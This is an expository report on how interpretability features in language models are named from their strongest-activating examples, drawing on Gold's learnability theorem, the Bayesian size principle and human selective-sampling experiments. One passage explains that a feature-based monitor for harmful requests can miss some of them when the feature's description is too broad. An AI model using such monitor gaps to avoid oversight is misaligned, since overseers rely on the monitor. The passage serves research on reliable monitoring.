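# Inferring what an interpretability feature means from its strongest positive examples

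## Features, what they respond to, and how they get their names

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, and it uses these to predict the next token. Researchers search those numbers for features, which are quantities that rise when the text has some recognizable property, such as being written in Arabic script. Training doesn't label features, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one responds to. The usual method is to collect the texts on which a feature reaches its highest values and write down what they have in common. Since 2023, another language model has often written this description. The feature's name therefore comes from a few strong positive examples,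 but it is used to describe everything the feature does.

### Features as functions

The simplest kind of feature is a neuron. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, contains a block that expands its input into a longer list of numbers, then compresses it again. A neuron is one entry in that longer list. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) adopts the definition that a neuron is active on an input when its value is positive.

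Many neurons are hard to name because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. Such a combination is a direction in the network's activations. If h(x) is the list of activations on an input x, and d is a direction, the dot product d · h(x) measures how far h(x) extends along d, so a direction, like a neuron, gives one number per input.

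A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds many directions at once. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h(x) ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i on the input. Bricken and colleagues used an SAE that computes fᵢ(x) as a weighted sum of the network's activations and replaces any negative result with zero. A penalty during training pushes most of the fᵢ(x) to zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features from a layer with 512 neurons.

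In this report, a feature is a neuron, a direction or an SAE unit, treated as a function f from an input to a number, called its activation. Since the network computes new values at every token, an "input" strictly means a text up to and including one particular token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a feature is a structure whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. We don't require this because it presupposes a known concept, which someone naming a feature has yet to find.

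To speak of what a feature responds to, one also needs a threshold θ. The feature is active on x when f(x) > θ, and its extension is the set of all inputs on which it is active:

E = {x : f(x) > θ}

Logicians use "extension" in the same way when they call the set of all planets the extension of "planet". For the SAE above, zero is the obvious threshold. Other designs have a built-in threshold. Barez and colleagues explain that a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any value below it to zero, while a top-k SAE keeps only the k largest values on each input, so a feature can be set to zero because other features had larger values.

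The choice of θ can change the answer a good deal. Bricken and colleagues found an SAE feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens. With θ at zero, 81% of the tokens in the feature's extension are Arabic. With θ at 5, 98% are. Among tokens that barely activate the feature, 25% are Arabic. The label "Arabic script" therefore describes almost all of the extension when θ is 5, but leaves out about a fifth of it when θ is zero.

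### From top examples to a description

People first named features by hand. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers examined the neurons of older language networks one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. This method does not scale to models with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, and published descriptions for all 307,200. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, give the basic recipe:

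1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, from the model's training data, through the model, and record every neuron's activation at every token.
2. For a given neuron, rank the excerpts by the highest activation that any single token in them reaches, and keep the first five.
3. Put those five into a prompt as a column of tokens, each with its activation beside it.
4. Ask GPT-4 for a short description of what the neuron responds to.

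The inputs at the top of such a ranking are the feature's top examples, and the language model that writes the description is the explainer. In the basic recipe, the explainer's only evidence about the neuron is five excerpts out of 60,000, or one in 12,000.

Doubts about the results date from the method's introduction. The paper's list of contributions credits Leo Gao, one of its authors, with first noticing that the descriptions were overly broad. In a shorter announcement under the same title, OpenAI wrote that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly when GPT-4 used them to predict activations. Even a high-scoring description, OpenAI added, could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text because it only describes a correlation.

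Later versions keep the outline and vary the details. Lee and colleagues objected that the column of tokens and numbers was hard to read and took an average of 2,338 tokens per prompt. They instead gave the explainer plain excerpts and a list of the most active tokens, which reduced the average to 959. When GPT-3.5 was the explainer, five of the authors rated the new descriptions 4.31 out of 5 and the old ones 3.49, without knowing which prompt had produced each description. With GPT-4, the ratings were nearly equal.

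Bricken and colleagues applied the method to SAE features, with Anthropic's Claude as the explainer. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) then built an open-source pipeline for the same purpose, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. It collects activations over 10 million tokens and gives the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature, at a cost of about $200 per million features. Unlike in the original method, these excerpts come from different levels of activation. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, offers a method closer to the original. It gives the explainer the 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten output tokens that the feature most promotes.

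By 2025, researchers routinely used language models to describe neurons or SAE features. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, call the approach of Bills and colleagues standard for both, and the survey by Feldhus and Kopf lists about a dozen studies that use a language model this way. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools that covers every layer of its open Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. It hopes researchers will use the collection to audit and debug AI systems. Early in 2026 Neuronpedia had pages for more than 64 million of the collection's features and was still uploading the automatic labels. Reading all these pages at one minute each would take a person working full time over five hundred years, so for most of these features the automatic label is probably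 the only description anyone will see.

Enthusiasm for SAEs has cooled somewhat. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the team behind the release had deprioritized fundamental research on them. Still, in 2026 Barez and colleagues described SAEs as a standard tool. The naming pipelines they cite infer each feature's concept from inputs that strongly activate it.

### Too broad and too narrow

A description based on a feature's displayed examples leaves open which other inputs activate the feature, as two labels from Neuronpedia show. One feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has the label "Time words", and the text beside it includes the phrase "before we fly out tomorrow night". The label and text don't settle whether the feature is also active on "Tuesday", "century" or "late". Another feature has the label "inclusion", with a text about items that may be "incorporated into separate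 bulletins". It could be active on "breakfast included", on "social inclusion", on both, or on neither.

A description has an extension too, namely the set C of all the inputs it covers. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), a description counts as the claim that a neuron is active on all and only the inputs that refer to some concept. If the claim is true, C and E are the same set. Paulo and colleagues likewise treat a description as a classifier that should separate active from inactive contexts. Such a classifier can fail in two ways:

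- Recall is the share of the feature's active inputs that the description covers, |E ∩ C| / |E|. When it is low, the description is too narrow, because the feature is active on inputs that the description leaves out.
- Precision is the share of the inputs covered by the description on which the feature is active, |E ∩ C| / |C|. When it is low, the description is too broad, because it covers inputs that leave the feature inactive.

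Suppose that a feature is active on 40 of the 10,000 sentences in a corpus, that these are exactly the sentences about citrus fruit, and that its top five examples are all about lemons. Each of the following descriptions fits all five examples.

| Description | Sentences covered | Active among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemons | 10 | 10 | 100% | 25% |
| Citrus fruit | 40 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
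| Fruit | 200 | 40 | 20% | 100% |
| Sour foods | 50 | 25 | 50% | 62.5% |

"Lemons" is too narrow and "fruit" is too broad. "Sour foods" is too broad because it includes vinegar and pickles, and too narrow because it excludes sweet oranges. An explainer that is given only the five lemon sentences has no counterexample to any of the four labels.

We don't have a complete list of the inputs that activate a real feature, so any measured precision or recall is an estimate that depends on the sample. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one large SAE for Gemma 2 9B were never active on 10 million tokens of a general web corpus. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%.

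Low precision also doesn't show whether the feature or its label is at fault. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) mentions a "flower" feature that might be active on a description of one kind of flower and inactive on another. The feature may not track a clean concept, or it may track one for which "flower" is the wrong word. Tian and colleagues see this as a particular problem for SAE features, which are learned approximations of what the model represents and can be faulty themselves.

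The original papers use terms that are easy to confuse with precision and recall. Bricken and colleagues say that a feature has high *specificity* for a context when the context is usually present while the feature is on, which is recall as defined above. They say it has high *sensitivity* when the feature is usually on while the context is present, which is precision. Tian and colleagues use "sensitivity" in the same sense. The terms are reversed because Anthropic's papers treat the feature as a test for the context, like a medical test for a disease, whereas precision and recall here measure how well the description predicts when the feature is on. (The medical analogy is loose, since a medical test's specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative.) Feldhus and Kopf call precision *purity* and recall *coverage*.

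For the Arabic feature, the description "Arabic script" has a recall of 81% at a threshold of zero. Its precision is below 100%, because in a random sample of text the feature was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A different Arabic feature was active on exactly those five.

Such gaps matter most when someone relies on the description without looking at the feature again. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for a specific feature among the uses of their method, and Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread have trained classifiers on feature activations to tell harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones. A monitor might raise an alarm whenever a "harmful requests" feature is active. If the description is too narrow, the alarm also goes off for other things, perhaps crime fiction, and the operators will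 soon notice. If it is too broad, the feature stays inactive on some harmful requests and the monitor misses them. More active examples can expose the first error but not the second, because the feature activated on all of them. Tian and colleagues use the same example of harmful requests to explain that activating examples show what a feature does, but not what it fails to do.

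## Generalizing from positive examples and the size principle

Active examples do not expose a description that is too broad. This problem is older than interpretability research and affects anyone who learns a concept from positive cases alone. Computer scientists first studied it as a problem about languages and proved that sometimes no amount of positive data is enough. Psychologists later asked why people who have seen only three or four examples of something usually avoid generalizing too far.

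### What positive examples cannot rule out

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a model of learning in which a language is a set of strings. The learner knows a collection of candidate languages, one of which is the target. It receives one piece of data at a time and names a candidate after each. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes the two kinds of data that Gold considered. A *text* contains only strings from the target, in any order, and eventually includes every one of them. An *informant* goes through all possible strings and labels each as inside or outside the target. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it names the right language and never changes its guess, though it doesn't have to know that it has reached that point. A collection is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in it.

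Gold proved that a collection of languages is not learnable from text if it contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. According to the abstract of his 1967 paper, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, even the regular languages, one of the simplest classes in computer science, are not learnable from text, while the much larger class of context-sensitive languages is learnable from an informant.

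Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains that the proof needs only a chain of sets, each inside the next. Numbers can stand in for strings, and the candidates are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. We show the learner the number 1 until it guesses {1}, then mix in 2 until it guesses {1, 2}, and continue this way with 3 and later numbers. A learner that keeps making these guesses eventually sees every number, so it has received a proper text for "all numbers", yet it never settles on that answer. If it instead jumps to "all numbers" at some stage and stays there, we can repeat the numbers shown so far forever. The target is then a finite set, but nothing the learner sees will contradict its guess. A negative example would help, because a learner told that 7 is outside the target can drop "all numbers" and choose the smallest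 set that contains everything it has seen.

The theorem's unlearnability result depends on how the candidate languages overlap, and Johnson also corrects the common misreading that it depends on how complicated they are. Any single language is trivially learnable by a learner that always guesses it, and an infinite collection of languages with no strings in common is learnable too. In the proof, the candidates are nested. Descriptions of a feature are often nested as well, as when lemons are citrus fruit and citrus fruit is fruit, so even a simple feature can be hard to name from positive examples.

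In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which collections of languages are learnable from text. Each language L in the collection must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of strings from L that no smaller candidate inside L fully contains, and the learner needs a procedure for listing the tell-tales. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) likens a tell-tale to a fingerprint. If "lemons", "citrus fruit" and "fruit" are the only candidates, a sentence about oranges is a tell-tale for "citrus fruit" because "lemons" doesn't cover it, and a sentence about apples is one for "fruit". If the candidates are the set of all positive whole numbers and every set {1, 2, …, n}, the full set has no tell-tale, because any finite list of numbers also fits inside one of the smaller sets.

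This suggests a cautious strategy, called the subset principle, of always guessing the smallest candidate that fits the data. Lange and colleagues explain that this is because a text can never show that a guess is too large. They also report that some collections can be learned from text only by a learner that sometimes guesses too broadly along the way. The strategy also fails when the examples are too narrow. Given five sentences about lemons, a learner following it guesses "lemons", even when the feature responds to all citrus fruit.

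*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) changes what counts as success by letting the learner name several candidates at once. Two are enough for the number example, because the learner can always list "all numbers" and the smallest finite set that fits. But for every list length k, some collection needs k + 1 candidates.

In another variant, the learner must produce new members of the language but need not identify it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that this is possible for every countable collection, including those that Gold's learner cannot identify. But their algorithm covers less and less of the language as it becomes more reliable. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that this trade-off is unavoidable for most collections and a large class of learners, including next-token predictors. Adding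 negative examples removes the trade-off for every countable collection. By analogy, a researcher may be able to write any number of new sentences that activate a feature and still not know its extension.

None of these theorems applies directly to naming a feature, because they concern infinite collections and unlimited data, whereas an explainer sees perhaps five or forty excerpts and has to choose at once. With a finite list of candidate descriptions and a text containing every active input, the subset principle would find the right description if it was on the list. The theorems are still relevant because an explainer choosing between two descriptions that both fit the positive examples needs a reason other than logical consistency to prefer the narrower one.

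### The size principle

One candidate is probability. Two hypotheses can both fit the examples while one makes them much less surprising.

The psychological work starts from a law that Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 about how someone who learns that an object x has some property judges whether another object y has it too. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, write the law as e^(−d(x, y)), where d is the psychological distance between the objects, or how different they seem. Generalization therefore drops quickly at first and then more slowly as distance increases. Shepard's explanation is that the learner doesn't know which set of objects has the property and considers many sets that contain x. The further y is from x, the fewer of those sets also contain y.

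Shepard's law covers one example. In 2001 Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended the theory to several. A hypothesis h is a set of objects that might be the concept's extension, and |h| is the number of objects in it. The learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability p(h), which expresses how plausible it was before any examples. After seeing a set X of n examples, the learner updates by Bayes' rule:

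p(h | X) ∝ p(X | h) × p(h)

The likelihood p(X | h) is the probability of seeing those examples if h is the true extension. It depends on where the examples came from:

- Under strong sampling, someone draws the examples at random from the concept itself. Each object in h then has a chance of 1/|h| on each draw, so p(X | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ if h contains all the examples, and 0 otherwise.
- Under weak sampling, someone picks objects without regard to the concept and then labels them. The choice of objects says nothing about h, so p(X | h) is the same constant for every hypothesis that fits the labels.

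The first formula gives the size principle. Among hypotheses that fit the examples, smaller ones gain support with each example because they spread their probability over fewer objects. If the concept were "animals", three random examples would be unlikely to all be dalmatians. This argument fails under weak sampling. If a child points at three dalmatians and asks whether each is a "blicket", three yeses give no reason to prefer "dalmatian" to "animal", because the child chose the dogs.

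Finally, the learner doesn't have to commit to one hypothesis. The probability that a new object y belongs to the concept is the total posterior probability of all the hypotheses that contain y:

p(y ∈ C | X) = Σ p(h | X), summed over every h that contains y

Generalization is therefore gradual while several hypotheses remain plausible, and close to all-or-nothing once one of them dominates.

### The number game

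Tenenbaum tested the theory with a guessing game in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 according to a simple rule. The player sees a few numbers drawn at random from those it accepts and judges which others it would accept.

Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. Both "powers of two" and "even numbers" fit. The range from 1 to 100 contains six powers of two, not counting 1, and 50 even numbers. If the program draws with replacement, the four examples have a probability of 1/6⁴, or 1 in 1,296, under the first rule and 1/50⁴, or 1 in 6.25 million, under the second. The ratio is (50/6)⁴, about 4,800 to 1 in favour of "powers of two". After a single example it is only about 8 to 1. Under weak sampling it stays at 1 to 1, however many powers of two appear.

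As a small example, suppose the only hypotheses are "powers of two", "even numbers" and "square numbers" (of which there are ten), with equal priors. The table gives the resulting probability that the program accepts each of three other numbers.

| New number | Strong, after 16 | Strong, after 16, 8, 2, 64 | Weak, after 16 | Weak, after 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 65% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
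| 36 | 42% | 0.02% | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 7% | 0.02% | 33% | 50% |

Under strong sampling, the extra examples nearly rule out 10, although no one has said that the program rejects it. Under weak sampling, the probability that the program accepts 10 rises, because the new examples eliminate "square numbers" and leave the other two rules equally probable.

The size principle alone isn't enough to identify the natural rule. The rule "powers of two, except 4 and 32" covers only the four examples, so its likelihood is 1/4⁴, about five times that of "powers of two". Tenenbaum mentions such rules as logically possible but psychologically implausible. In the model, only the prior can offset their higher likelihood. A learner with a bad prior could apply the size principle correctly and still infer a rule that only lists the examples. This matters when the learner is a language model, whose prior may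 differ from a person's.

The same arithmetic applies to the citrus feature, which is active on 40 sentences out of 10,000. Five random draws from those 40 would favour "citrus fruit" over "fruit", which covers 200 sentences, by 5⁵ or 3,125 to 1. This comparison needs no inactive sentences. If all five draws happened to be about lemons, which account for ten of the 40, the size principle would wrongly favour "lemons" over "citrus fruit" by 4⁵ or 1,024 to 1, but random sampling would produce such a set only once in 1,024 times. The principle is reliable because random sampling makes misleading samples rare, but feature descriptions usually rest on the strongest examples instead of random ones.

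Under the size principle, a few examples can be strong evidence against a description that is several times too broad, but they are only weak evidence against one that is slightly too broad. If the broader of two descriptions covers 10% more inputs than the narrower one, five examples favour the narrower by 1.1⁵, or about 1.6 to 1. Fifty examples would favour it by about 117 to 1.

### How people generalize

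In Tenenbaum's number game, eight people saw sets of example numbers that a program accepts and, for each set, rated the probability that it would accept each of 30 test numbers. After seeing only 16, they rated most test numbers fairly similarly, slightly preferring 8 to 9 and 17 to 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they gave nearly all test numbers ratings close to 1 if they were powers of two and close to 0 if they weren't. The examples 16, 23, 19 and 20 suggest no simple rule, and after seeing these, people gave lower ratings to more distant numbers, with ratings below one half for numbers more than two or three beyond the examples.

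Tenenbaum compared the ratings with three models, all using 5,083 hypotheses: 33 mathematical properties and every run of consecutive numbers between 1 and 100. The full Bayesian model accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings (R² = 0.91). A version without the size principle, equivalent to assuming weak sampling, accounted for 74%, and a version that always used the smallest fitting hypothesis accounted for 47%. That last model is essentially the subset principle, and it generalized too narrowly from a single example. People evidently favour small hypotheses but still give larger ones some weight.

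The evidence is limited by the small number of participants and the model's two adjustable parameters. The instructions also described the examples as random, so the result shows what people do when told that sampling is strong, but not what they assume when they aren't told this.

In the same paper's word-learning experiment, participants saw photographs of objects with an invented name, such as "blicket", and picked other blickets from 24 test objects. Some trials showed one example, and others showed three, which could be all dalmatians, different dogs, or different animals. After one example, generalization decreased gradually as objects became less similar to it. After three, participants mostly kept to the narrowest category that fit the examples, so they took "blicket" to mean dalmatian after seeing three dalmatians. The full model's R² was 0.98, compared with 0.83 without the size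 principle and 0.76 using only the smallest hypothesis. Generalization narrows much more slowly when many overlapping hypotheses have similar sizes. In a task where the concepts were rectangles in a space of continuous measurements, the narrowing took around 50 examples.

Fei Xu and Tenenbaum published a fuller study of word learning in 2007, with both preschool children and adults, and found the same narrowing. Spencer and colleagues challenged it in 2011, reporting that the narrowing appeared when the three examples were shown together but not when they were shown one after another. If so, easy visual comparison might cause it, without any reasoning about samples. Lewis and Frank re-examined the dispute in 2018, in 12 experiments with 600 participants, and reproduced both sets of findings. They concluded that the difference depended on whether the one-example trials came before or after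 the three-example trials, and that the timing of the examples mattered little. The narrowing is therefore real, but it is sensitive to how participants interpret the task. Tenenbaum's number game put the single-example trials first, so trial order may also have affected its comparison between one example and four.

Peterson and Griffiths looked for the size principle in similarity judgments, which don't involve learning a new concept. They reasoned that two objects seem similar because they share properties, and that a property should count for more when fewer objects have it. Two animals that both have stripes should seem more alike than two that both have legs. If the size principle holds exactly, a property's weight is proportional to 1/|h|, where |h| is now the number of objects with that property. A plot of log weight against log |h| should then be a line with slope −1.

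Peterson and Griffiths estimated the weights by regression, from people's similarity ratings and lists of each object's properties. In 15 categories such as birds, tools and clothing, the correlation between log size and log weight was always negative. It averaged −0.43 and was statistically significant in 13 of them. The average was −0.63 in 17 smaller datasets, but it should be treated with caution because the regression often kept only a few properties, and the perfect correlation for fish comes from two points. For five sets of 120 photographs, they took the properties from the units of an image-recognition network, and the correlations ranged from −0.32 to −0.48.

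The effect has a consistent direction, but its strength varies a lot, and Peterson and Griffiths found no explanation for the variation. The effect is also weak evidence that people assume strong sampling. Peterson and Griffiths cite a 2010 argument by Navarro and Perfors that the same relation would arise without any sampling assumption if people learned properties shared by similar things.

Direct tests of the sampling assumption give mixed results. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, asked people to extend a property from some cases to others. People followed the size principle more often when the task made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but even with explicit strong sampling they did not follow it consistently. Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012) proposed that people assume a mixture of strong and weak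 sampling. In their model, each example comes from the concept with probability θ and from the whole domain otherwise. In two experiments with simple one-dimensional concepts, most people's judgments fitted some mixture, though θ varied greatly between people.

A mixture can still support a firm conclusion. In the number game, the probability of each example becomes θ/|h| + (1 − θ)/100. The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 then favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 1,200 to 1 at θ = 0.5, and still by about 30 to 1 at θ = 0.1. Someone with considerable doubts about strong sampling can therefore reasonably reject a rule that is eight times too broad. But the mixture assumes that each example is drawn at random, either from the concept or from everything, so it doesn't describe an excerpt that someone chose because it had the highest activation in the corpus.

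## What changes when the examples are the strongest ones

A feature's top examples are the inputs that activate it most strongly, so they leave out all inputs with lower activations, however many of those also activate the feature. This differs from both strong sampling, which draws at random from the feature's extension, and weak sampling, which picks inputs without regard to the feature.

Psychologists already have sampling models for other kinds of selection. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) mentions pedagogical sampling, where a teacher picks helpful examples, and adds rhetorical sampling, where a speaker picks persuasive ones. For selection by a mechanism, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, multiply the usual likelihood by a "survivor function", which equals 1 for data the mechanism lets through and 0 for data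 it blocks. Strong and weak sampling are special cases. They leave truncation, which excludes cases whose measured value is too low or too high, for future work. Ranking by activation is a form of truncation, where the cut-off is the activation of the last example on the list.

### The likelihood of a top list

To say how probable a top list is, a hypothesis has to predict how strongly each input activates the feature, as well as which inputs do. Write f_h(x) for the activation that hypothesis h predicts on x. For a cut-off t, the tail under h is the set of inputs in the corpus that reach it:

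T_h(t) = {x in the corpus : f_h(x) ≥ t}

If someone draws a set X of n examples at random from the inputs at or above t, and all of them lie in the predicted tail, their probability is

p(X | h) = 1 / |T_h(t)|ⁿ

This formula is the size principle with the tail in place of the extension. Two hypotheses with the same tail therefore receive the same support, even if one extends ten times further below the cut-off.

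An actual top list contains the whole tail rather than a random draw from it. A hypothesis that predicts a complete order gives the list a probability of 1 or 0. Many hypotheses predict only that some group of m inputs outranks all the others. If the order within the group is random, each set of k top examples from it has a probability of 1 in C(m, k), the number of ways to choose k things from m. Inputs outside the group don't affect this probability either.

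A top list contains some negative evidence. Since it is complete down to t, no unlisted input in the corpus has a higher activation than the last example. If "active" meant "at or above t", the list would contain exactly the inputs in the corpus on which the feature is active. But the usual threshold is zero or close to it, and the list doesn't show which inputs have activations between that threshold and t.

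### The number game with strengths

A made-up example shows how much evidence this removes. Suppose a feature takes the numbers from 1 to 100 as inputs, and the four that activate it most are 16, 8, 2 and 64, in that order. As before, there are six powers of two, not counting 1, and 50 even numbers. The table compares three hypotheses, treating the order as random where a hypothesis doesn't specify it.

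| Hypothesis | Probability of this top four | Seventh-ranked number |
|---|---|---|
| Only powers of two | 1 in 360 | Inactive |
| All even numbers, most strongly powers of two | 1 in 360 | Active |
| All even numbers, with strength unrelated to which | 1 in 5.5 million | Active |

When the four numbers were random draws, they favoured "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 4,800 to 1. As the four strongest examples, they still count against the hypothesis in the last row by about 15,000 to 1, which is higher because a ranking can't repeat a number. But the ratio between "only powers of two" and "all even numbers, most strongly powers of two" is exactly 1 to 1, so the examples don't change the relative plausibility of these two hypotheses.

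Both hypotheses predict that the next two numbers in the ranking are 4 and 32, so those numbers can't distinguish between them. The seventh number can, because the feature's activation on it is zero if only powers of two activate the feature and above zero if all even numbers do. In the second case, the seventh number is something like 10 or 36.

Descriptions usually leave strength out. "Even numbers" covers both of the last two rows, so its likelihood depends on which pattern of strengths one expects. Let w be the probability that a feature responding to all even numbers responds most strongly to powers of two, and suppose that its order is otherwise random. The top four then favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a ratio of

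1 / (w + (1 − w)/15,000)

This ratio is about 99 to 1 when w is 1% and about 10 to 1 when w is 10%. It can never exceed 1/w, no matter how many powers of two are at the top of the list, because a single fact about the feature, that it responds most to powers of two, accounts for all of them at once. In the previous section's mixture of strong and weak sampling, every new example multiplied the evidence because each was a separate draw.

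The citrus feature has the same problem. Five randomly drawn citrus sentences were strong evidence against "fruit". If the five are the strongest examples, they fit "all fruit, most strongly citrus" just as well as "citrus", so they no longer count against the broader description. If all five are about lemons, they fit both "only lemons" and "all citrus fruit, most strongly lemons". Someone who treats them as random draws will settle on "lemons", which is too narrow.

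### Longer lists and larger corpora

Lengthening a list of top examples doesn't help decide between two hypotheses until the list reaches the rank at which they disagree. If a feature could represent either lemons or citrus fruit in general, and every lemon sentence outranks every other citrus sentence, then in a corpus with ten lemon sentences the first ten examples fit both hypotheses and the eleventh is the first that can distinguish them. In a corpus a hundred times larger with the same proportion of lemon sentences, the first such example is number 1,001. A list of fixed length therefore covers a smaller part of the feature's range as the corpus grows.

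Lemon sentences can take nearly all the top places even when their activations overlap a good deal with those of other citrus sentences. Suppose that activations are normally distributed with a mean of 10 for lemon sentences and 8 for other citrus sentences, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the other citrus sentences are three times as common. In a corpus of 10,000 sentences, about one in ten of the top five places goes to another citrus fruit, on average. In a corpus of a million, about one in 700 does. The larger corpus raises the activation needed for the top five to a level that some lemon sentences reach but almost no other citrus sentences do.

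Rare inputs can also fill the list of top examples. Suppose the feature responds most strongly to yuzu, a Japanese citrus fruit that appears in one sentence in a million. A sample of 60,000 sentences has about a 6% chance of including any yuzu sentence, so the top examples will probably be about lemons. A corpus of ten million sentences should contain about ten yuzu sentences, enough to fill a top five. The top examples can therefore suggest different names for the same feature, depending on the size of the corpus.

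Repeated text has a similar effect, since a passage copied across many web pages can appear several times among the top examples, and near-copies provide little more evidence than a single example. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), which applies SAEs to mixture-of-experts language models, took top examples from 1.5 billion tokens of text. These examples were often highly similar, which biased the explainer towards the literal surface pattern they shared.

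Indirect evidence suggests that the corpus matters in practice. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe SAE features, then scored how well each description predicted activations. They did this on several corpora, including the Pile and C4, two large collections of general text. The ten best-scoring features on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than chance would predict. The researchers attribute this partly to which activating examples each corpus supplied. However, the wording of the descriptions stayed similar by automatic measures, so the result is stronger evidence that the scores are unstable than that the descriptions change.

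### When the strongest examples are enough

Top examples work as well as random ones if activation strength is unrelated to the kind of input. Suppose the feature is active on all citrus sentences, and its activation varies among them because of something irrelevant, such as sentence length. Ranking by activation then amounts to drawing citrus sentences at random, and the size principle applies in full. The last row of the number table shows this case.

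A feature whose activation is close to all-or-nothing often meets this condition, because when it is active, its activation varies little between kinds of input. But a ranking ignores the size of the gaps. If lemon sentences all have an activation of 1.01 and other citrus sentences 1.00, lemon sentences still take every place at the top. For the condition to hold, the remaining differences must be unrelated to the kind of input.

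The list is also informative if it is long enough to run out of active inputs, as the seventh-ranked number showed. Lists often run out in small corpora. van der Ben and colleagues used samples of 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens each, and requiring ten activating examples removed 51% of the features they had for Apertus-8B, an open language model. For a feature with fewer than ten, the top ten would include every active sequence in the sample and some inactive ones. But a small corpus may lack whole kinds of input that the feature responds to.

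Some pipelines add examples with weaker activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes how SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, gives the explainer ten passages around the highest activations and five more from below the top group, drawn with probability proportional to activation. The likelihood of such a draw is the input's predicted activation divided by the total over all the inputs still available, so weakly activating inputs affect the likelihood again. In the number example, suppose that all even numbers activate the feature, and that 4 and 32, which remain after the top four, activate it ten times as strongly as each of the other 44. One weighted draw then has a 69% chance (44 out of 64) of picking a number that isn't a power of two, which would rule out "only powers of two".

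### Do people allow for how examples were selected?

Drawing the correct inference from a top list requires knowing how the list was made. Hayes and colleagues tested whether people use this kind of knowledge by giving them identical samples with different explanations of how the samples were selected. In the first of four experiments, 100 students imagined that they were studying the animals on an island. All of them saw 20 small birds with "plaxium blood". Half read that the expedition had been able to sample only small birds, and half that it had sampled only animals that tested positive for plaxium. The students then estimated how many out of ten animals of each of six kinds (sparrows, pigeons, owls, ostriches, mice and lizards) would have plaxium blood.

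If any animal with plaxium could enter the sample, 20 small birds in a row suggest that other animals lack it, but the absence of other animals is uninformative if only small birds could enter. The students did generalize more narrowly when any animal with plaxium could enter. The data were about 14 times more probable if there was an effect than if there was none (this ratio is the Bayes factor).

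A top list resembles the sample restricted to small birds, since in both cases the selection explains why other kinds are missing. But the top list is a harder case because the ranking selects examples by the quantity the reader wants to learn about, whereas the restriction to small birds has nothing to do with plaxium.

Half the students in each group also saw five other animals that lacked plaxium. This strongly narrowed generalization among students who had read that only small birds were eligible (a Bayes factor above 10,000), but had no clear effect on those who had read that the animals were screened for plaxium (1.4). So negative examples were most useful where the selection had hidden the alternatives, as a ranking does.

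The second experiment, with 225 people recruited online, replaced the birds with rocks on an imaginary planet. A robot collected small rocks either because its claw could hold nothing larger or because its camera detected plaxium. After two rocks, the explanation made no clear difference to judgments about larger rocks. It did make a difference after six, with a Bayes factor of about 2,700, and the evidence was even stronger after twelve.

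The absence of some kinds of example is informative only if those kinds are common enough. In the third experiment, 789 participants were told that small rocks outnumbered large ones by about 6 to 1, or the reverse, and this did not clearly change how the selection rule affected their judgments. In the fourth, 423 participants saw a picture showing an imbalance of about 25 to 1, and the rule's effect did change. When large rocks were rare, the two groups no longer clearly differed in their judgments about the largest rocks.

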